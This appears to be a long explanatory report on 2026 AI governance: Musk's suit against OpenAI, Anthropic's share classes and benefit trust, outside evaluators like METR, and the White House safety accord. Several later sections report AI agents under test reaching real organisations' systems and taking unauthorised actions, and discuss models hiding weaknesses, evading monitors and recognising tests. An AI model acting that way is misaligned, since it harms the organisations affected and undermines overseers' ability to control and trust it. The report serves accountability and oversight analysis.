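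The court first dismissed three claims that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them, according to a brief by OpenAI (2026). He could still argue that OpenAI had broken the terms of his own gifts, but he needed to show that the gifts had created a charitable trust, in which the recipient must use money for a particular purpose. A donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting into a business, the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025). In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear and let the claim go to trial. She also ruled that Musk had not lost standing by donating through an intermediary, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

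The trial began in Oakland in late April. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

The jury did not settle that argument because it found on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue. He said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in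 2019, the Daily Journal reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, but the case left open whether his gifts had created a trust that he could enforce, and whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor in a similar position, because an organisation may drift from its mission over several years without one obvious breach. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce OpenAI's mission.

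There are good reasons to be wary of wider rights to sue. Musk was trying to break up a competitor, and a court can't easily tell a donor's concern for a charity from a rival's interest in damaging it. But the attorneys general have many other charities to supervise and may have political reasons to avoid a fight with a large employer. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and tax payments. Musk's lawsuit also forced Kolter and Taylor to answer questions in public, which neither state had done.

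### Whether the settlement strengthened the foundation

How well the settlement protects OpenAI's mission depends on what one compares it with. OpenAI's 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit with a large fortune and little say over the business. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than that proposal would have. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, campaigned against the 2024 proposal. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which introduces an interview with him, says the final version "goes a fair way towards protecting the original mission".

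The foundation has lost a good deal since the 2019 design. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, and now it does so only on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. A contract to supply the Pentagon, for example, could be a safety issue or an ordinary sale. The foundation also gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap, which could have been enormous if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI.

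The board used to have broader formal powers, but it couldn't make its most important decision last a week. Its new powers are narrower, but they may prove more effective because two state governments back them.

Aprill questions whether the directors will use them. She told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well OpenAI is governed, because the law doesn't require it to make much public. She also worries about the directors who sit on both boards, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further when the deal was announced, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against that, though a short delay costs the company much less than a cancelled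 model.

Aprill's first concern would be easier to address than her second. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and OpenAI could use those reports to list each time the committee intervened and to publish the contract that gives the committee its powers. The temptation of profit will probably grow, since OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the foundation's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale.

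## Anthropic's trust and founder votes

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a for-profit company that no charity controls. In 2023 the company gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a growing number of its directors. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it created a single special share that gives the founders a majority in most shareholder votes. The trust can elect most of the board, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no stated power of its own to stop a model.

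### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. Buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes that the company describes in its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
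| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders, through a company they own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

If every other investor voted to make Anthropic pay for an outside safety audit and the founders opposed it, the proposal would fail, even if Anthropic issued more shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company warned Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, so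 they have far more votes than their stake alone would give them.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder can lose a place in the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The share ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Because successors can take a founder's place, the share could last a long time.

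### Who elects the directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Class A and Class F shareholders vote together to elect the other three, which in practice means the founders choose them. Two of the three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Going public moved control of the third seat from outside investors to the founders.

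The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, is the best account of the board before the share sale. The trust had filled all four of its seats by April 2026, but one of its directors, the technology executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors the trust had elected and three it had not. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he could have had the deciding vote in a dispute between the trust's directors and the founders unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

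In late October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House. The trust appears to have elected both. But because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise have only independent members.

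### How the trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board, which included two of the founders, chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee, it said these elections happen "in consultation with Anthropic", which could mean that the company is consulted as a courtesy or that it has something close to a veto.

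The trust agreement would presumably settle that question and set out how a trustee can be removed before a term ends. Anthropic had not published the agreement when loops wrote. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, was also private.

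The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A child can usually sue the trustees of a badly run family trust, but an ordinary member of the public has no comparable right against Anthropic's trustees, even though they are supposed to look after the interests of humanity.

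The trust had four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the only one left from the original five. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems fair, since the trustees are distinguished and have experience of large institutions, but none of them made a career in the technical study of AI risk. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did make such a career, but he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

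The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to keep its executives happy, even without owning shares, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Brundage and colleagues proposed a waiting period for auditors who move to the companies they audit, and the same rule would make sense for trustees who join Anthropic.

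### Overriding the trust

To change a Delaware company's charter, the board normally has to propose the change and shareholders then vote on it. The founders can win the vote, but they can't make the trust's four directors propose a change. Delaware law also usually gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that would weaken its special rights. In the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent.

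The trust agreement may offer another route. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, but did not give the percentages required. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier LessWrong post, warned that the agreement could easily leave the trust without practical power, even if its drafters had meant well.

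The employees' new Class E shares may provide the missing votes. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible, since the class would otherwise have little obvious use, but Anthropic says on the prospectus cover only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November, before the sale. Mowshowitz's conclusion is therefore best treated as one careful reader's account of an early version, and the final rules may differ.

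If it is right, the size of the required majority matters a lot. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Sam Altman within days of his firing. A similar revolt at Anthropic could have legal force. The people who could override the trust would also have the most money at stake, since many employees own shares and the trustees own none. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but each would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price.

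### Who decides whether to release a model

A company's board can legally overrule its chief executive on almost anything, including a product launch. Anthropic's trust has less power. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company and choose directors, while executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude.

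Under the September charter, the company had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or changing the ownership of most of its shares. The trust could then ask its directors to object, but it had no vote of its own on the transfer. Bilanz's description of the trust as able to block important decisions is therefore true only in a limited sense.

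The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for models with dangerous abilities, gave the chief executive and a designated safety officer the final decision on whether to deploy such a model. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

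Suppose the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a model that Thursday, and they thought it was too dangerous to release. They could tell Dario Amodei and ask their directors to call a board meeting. If all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed, the board could order a delay. If one of the four disagreed, the trustees could replace that director, but by Thursday they would have to find someone willing to serve and explain a highly technical dispute to the candidate.

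The trust's main power is therefore closer to the one OpenAI's board used in 2023 than to the OpenAI committee's right to halt a single release. There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust removing a director or of the company's directors outvoting the founders.

### The balancing duty and who can enforce it

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

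Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in striking the balance. They satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. If a three-month delay would cost Anthropic $10 billion but allow better testing of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the directors could lawfully choose the delay. They could also lawfully release the model after reading the test results and seriously discussing the danger. The duty protects directors who want to put safety first, but it seldom requires directors to do so. In a headline, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) called this sort of freedom "wiggle room".

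Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

Going public therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, when it was still private, and 2% of that was more than $19 billion. Now a thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could sue together. A campaign group could also buy enough stock to sue, much as activists buy shares to speak at annual meetings.

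People who own no shares can't sue on this ground, even if one of Anthropic's models injures them, though like the Boeing families they may be able to sue for damages. The trust also seems to be excluded, because its single share has no financial value and is far less than 2% of the total. It could replace the directors but apparently couldn't sue them for neglecting humanity's interests. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, so it has no public guardian like the two attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI.

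Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to publish a report every year. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But the company chose the five goals in the report and assessed its own progress towards them. The trust writes a closing commentary, which is a reasonable place for it to disagree in public.

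In a commentary published before the share sale, Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The balancing duty illustrates why, because it permits directors to act well but leaves nearly everything else to the people who choose them.

### Insulation from investors

One argument for Anthropic's structure is that it protects the company from the pressure that public shareholders can apply. A fund manager who has to report results every three months may want a model released now, even if a delay would be better for everyone over ten years. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might make decisions that hurt its finances, and the founders' votes make it hard for shareholders to punish them for doing so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is meant for moments when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond its own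 business. At such moments, it helps if the trustees don't stand to profit from a model's release. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management.

Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic at least divides control among seven people who have worked together for years, whereas Meta and SpaceX each concentrate it in one person. Anthropic has also given up some revenue, for instance by limiting access to Mythos Preview and choosing not to develop models that generate images and video.

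But insulating a company from investors who want quick profits also insulates it from investors who want more caution. This is useful only when shareholders are pushing in the wrong direction, and Meta's history suggests they aren't always. Some of its investors spent years raising concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

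The founders also face pressure from competitors and suppliers that no class of shares can remove. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research, and that it won't slow down unless its competitors do too. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Amazon and Google have no general votes, but they supply much of that computing power, and Microsoft's part in OpenAI's crisis showed how much influence a supplier can have.

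The founders' control and the trust's power can also work against each other. If the founders are trustworthy, their special share protects the mission, and the trust is a useful backup for when they leave. The trust matters more if the founders change, or if they sincerely convince themselves that a dangerous model is safe. The trustees would then have to confront the founders, who helped choose the first trustees, are still consulted about new ones, and may be able to override the trustees with the employees' help. It would have been better to make the override hardest to use when the founders and trustees disagree about safety.

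### Comparing Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

If corporate structure matters, companies with different structures should behave differently. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), written for the AI Now Institute, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque examines this by comparing three developers that all claim to be building AI for humanity's benefit. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a business with capped profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. Lévesque describes each legal structure, assesses the company's conduct against its mission, and considers how anyone could enforce that mission.

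This design is sensible because Alphabet shows how a developer behaves without a special structure, and OpenAI's changes allow a comparison of the same company at different times. Lévesque concludes that the structures make little difference, because the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests.

The main explanation is that AI is so expensive that a company has to keep raising money regardless of its charter. Lévesque points out that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's restructurings in 2019 and 2025 fit this explanation well.

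The claim about *any* conflict is too strong, though. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when it stood to lose billions of dollars, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Both decisions may also have helped the companies' reputations, and so their business in the long run, but if every costly decision counts as marketing, no evidence could show that a company had put its mission first.

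Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of their structures. They have different leaders, products and histories, and Alphabet can pay for AI out of its advertising business. They also compete for many of the same customers, which could make them behave alike even if their structures had some effect. Anthropic might have released Mythos Preview to everyone if it had been an ordinary corporation, but there is no way to check.

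The comparison is least informative about Anthropic's trust. Up to October 2026, directors elected by the trust seem to have held a board majority for only about a month, between Narasimhan's arrival in April and Kreps's departure in May. Anthropic's conduct before then reveals a good deal about its founders but very little about what the trust would do with a majority. Lévesque's evidence does support the narrower conclusion that none of the three structures has freed a developer from needing investors' money.

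## Outside evaluators of AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust get most of what they know about models from the companies themselves. An outside evaluator can check some of that information. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the argument was weak, and Anthropic had no obligation to act on that criticism. METR staff now work inside Anthropic with much better access but still can't stop a model from being released.

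### Anthropic's argument

On 14 August Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The assessment focused on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a model Anthropic has no plans to release.

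Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across its behaviour without anyone having noticed. A model might still misbehave only in rare situations that the tests didn't cover, but the company expects little harm from that too, and thinks its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

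Anthropic argues that a model working on the company's own software probably does not want to hide a weakness in it, would struggle to hide one well, and would probably be caught by a code review or an automated monitor. The argument could hold even if one of these claims were wrong. But if safety depends mainly on the model's lack of skill at doing harm in secret, the danger will grow as the model improves. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might be better at acting in secret than it believed, that this ability could change suddenly in larger models, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

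### Why METR agreed and still objected

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work for METR "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

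METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. These views are compatible, just as a doctor may be fairly sure that a healthy twenty-year-old has no heart disease and still think that the patient's test would have missed it.

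Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report alone could therefore leave readers feeling safer than they should. METR could tell readers that the missing examples were unfavorable without revealing them, which is one of the most useful things an outside evaluator can do. But readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

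METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, but other evidence that had appeared since the model's release led it to accept that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

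METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions after criticising the evidence for them. It had a good reason at least in May, when the newer evidence included METR's own tests. Because METR agreed about the overall level of risk in all three reviews, nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR found the risk unacceptably high.

METR's October review also covered only misalignment, one of the report's three subjects, so its agreement is no reassurance about the other two. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in one of those, the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic revealed that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters.

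### Who noticed the summer incidents

METR had a report to review, whereas in the summer of 2026 someone first had to notice that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real organisations' systems. OpenAI's own engineers saw the first signs in May but did not understand them until July.

METR investigated the OpenAI incident afterwards and published its findings in August. On 21 September a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, people's success in stopping this incident is no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems. The panel's outside view was useful but came about two months too late to affect what happened.

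Anthropic searched for similar incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported three on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its automated search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. The records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has notified everyone affected. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident for longer if it had not had to prepare for an outside review.

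The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed another incident itself. During its tests of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its own account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is the clearest case of an evaluator catching a problem and telling the public. But the institute's own precautions were also at fault, because it had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its standard practice at the time, which it has since changed.

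Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about this letter. The company later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security but also described two problems with the models' alignment, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A member of Congress who read only the letter could have thought that changing network settings would mostly fix the problem.

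### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should have outside evaluators working inside it, and committed Anthropic to doing this. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the text quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). They would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

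Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employees internal access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are a little like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, except that those inspectors work for a regulator. Three weeks later, METR published two reports based on extensive access to Anthropic.

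Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. It notes that developers promised under a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR has tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and reported gaps, but that was a short exercise, whereas Altman promised a permanent presence.

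### The terms of access

Anthropic chose METR as an outside evaluator. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI can go wrong, own no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. The problem is hard to avoid because few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other.

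Meta's Oversight Board began with the same weakness. Meta picked many of its first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of those first members.

METR is funded by donors, which gives it some protection from the companies it evaluates. But donations may not cover permanent teams at every frontier developer, and charging the developers fees would create a conflict of interest, a concern Brundage and colleagues raise in their proposals for frontier AI auditing. Just Security's article suggests an industry-wide fund, so that no reviewer depends on a single company the way the Oversight Board depends on Meta. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

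Evaluators have gained the most in access. METR had read unredacted company documents before, including for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but a report contains only what its authors chose to include. The October review therefore seems close to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, at which an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The embedded team can look for evidence itself, which should put it higher on the scale. It is still far from the top level, at which an auditor could rule out material deception, because six people can examine only a small part of what a company of Anthropic's size does.

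Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to repeat a company's tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out that repeating them may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An AI agent's abilities also depend on the software around the model, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the whole agent can do.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it says it can't veto the embedded team's findings. It can still redact material in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. The first results were discouraging. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to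 list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Redactions mattered much less in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November METR had seen more of Anthropic's evidence than it had for the October review, but it could show the public less of what it relied on.

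Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Other scientists can then form their own views, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Time is another constraint. The October review appeared more than three months after the date it covered, and a developer can release a new model in less time than that. An embedded team could raise a problem before a release. Brundage and colleagues' levels also reflect this difference, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous verification. But working inside a company all year doesn't guarantee enough time with any particular model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long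 to check them, so that outsiders would notice if the checks kept getting shorter.

These arrangements do not force a company to act on a bad finding. METR criticised the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Revising a report is a reasonable way to correct a miscounted survey, but it would be an inadequate response to a dangerous model. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. According to Just Security, the company largely dropped this promise in February 2026, and its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If METR found the safeguards inadequate now, Anthropic would decide for itself whether to pause.

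Meta has given up more control in one respect, because the Oversight Board's decisions on individual cases are binding. For example, the board overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities. But restoring a video requires little of Meta, and the board's broader recommendations aren't binding.

### Security, trade secrets and speed

AI companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help someone get around them, and every extra person with access is another target for spies. Having evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment reduces the risk of spying. Security therefore justifies vetting evaluators and keeping some details from the public, but it is a weak reason to withhold evidence from vetted evaluators.

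Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing this information protects Anthropic's lead over competitors. It may also protect the public, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research, and publishing the best methods could speed up the whole industry. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one Anthropic acted on. A neutral arbiter with permission to see the material could settle disputes about what belongs in the agreed categories.

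Companies also worry that a long review will let competitors get ahead. This is a fair concern when the evaluator starts work just before a release, but less so when it has followed the model through training. A rushed review may be worse than none if customers and officials remember that METR agreed the risk was low but not how little evidence it had.

The greatest threat to METR's independence is probably that Anthropic can end the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, and Gyges argues that authority a company can revoke is no real check on it. METR's October review is some evidence against this, since it was blunt about Anthropic even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. But METR didn't ask Anthropic to give up any revenue in that review. METR would be under much more pressure if it concluded that Anthropic should not release its next model.

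### What evaluators contribute to accountability

Evaluators help most with the early stages of accountability as Bovens defines it. METR, for example, gets information the public can't, questions the company's explanation and publishes a judgement.

That judgement is less firm than a financial auditor's because there are few agreed standards to judge against. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks most of those claims are still too vague to verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. For now, Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do. Both views may be right, but about different claims. An auditor could already check whether a company has cut its test systems off from the internet as promised, but couldn't certify that a model has no hidden aims.

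Evaluators can't impose consequences beyond bad publicity, and the people a dangerous model might harm had no say in choosing them. Their findings matter most when someone with more power uses them. Anthropic's directors could cite METR's October review to demand better monitoring, and members of Congress could use it to question Amodei. In court, directors who had knowingly ignored a serious warning from METR would find it harder to argue that they had overseen the company's risks in good faith. But as in the Boeing case, a claim against them for failing to oversee those risks would belong to the company and its shareholders, not to the people the model had harmed.

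## The 2026 White House accord and binding law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders check their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and nobody outside a company can enforce it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind AI developers. The two American laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. Under the EU law, the European Commission can also take a model off the market.

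### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

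Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. The first is internal controls. During training and after release, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It should also make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's break-ins during testing. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must act, so two companies could find the same alarming ability in their models and both keep the promise to monitor, even if one shelved its model and the other released it.

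Next, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Such a team can catch a lot if managers listen to it. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. A second internal team might have been ignored too.

Each company should also have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working. This requirement is so broad that METR's team inside Anthropic could meet it, but apparently so could a consultant who spent a week reading documents. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls work, so a company could pass the audit by setting itself a lenient standard and applying it perfectly.

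Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company deals with their findings. This may be the most useful of the four steps, because Delaware's duty of oversight makes it risky for directors to ignore a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees. Independence is harder to secure at Meta or at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, because Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect the directors.

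### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it was "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The first description is fairer, because the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. A moral obligation can influence people who care about their reputations, but a constitution also gives courts and legislatures ways to restrain those who break it.

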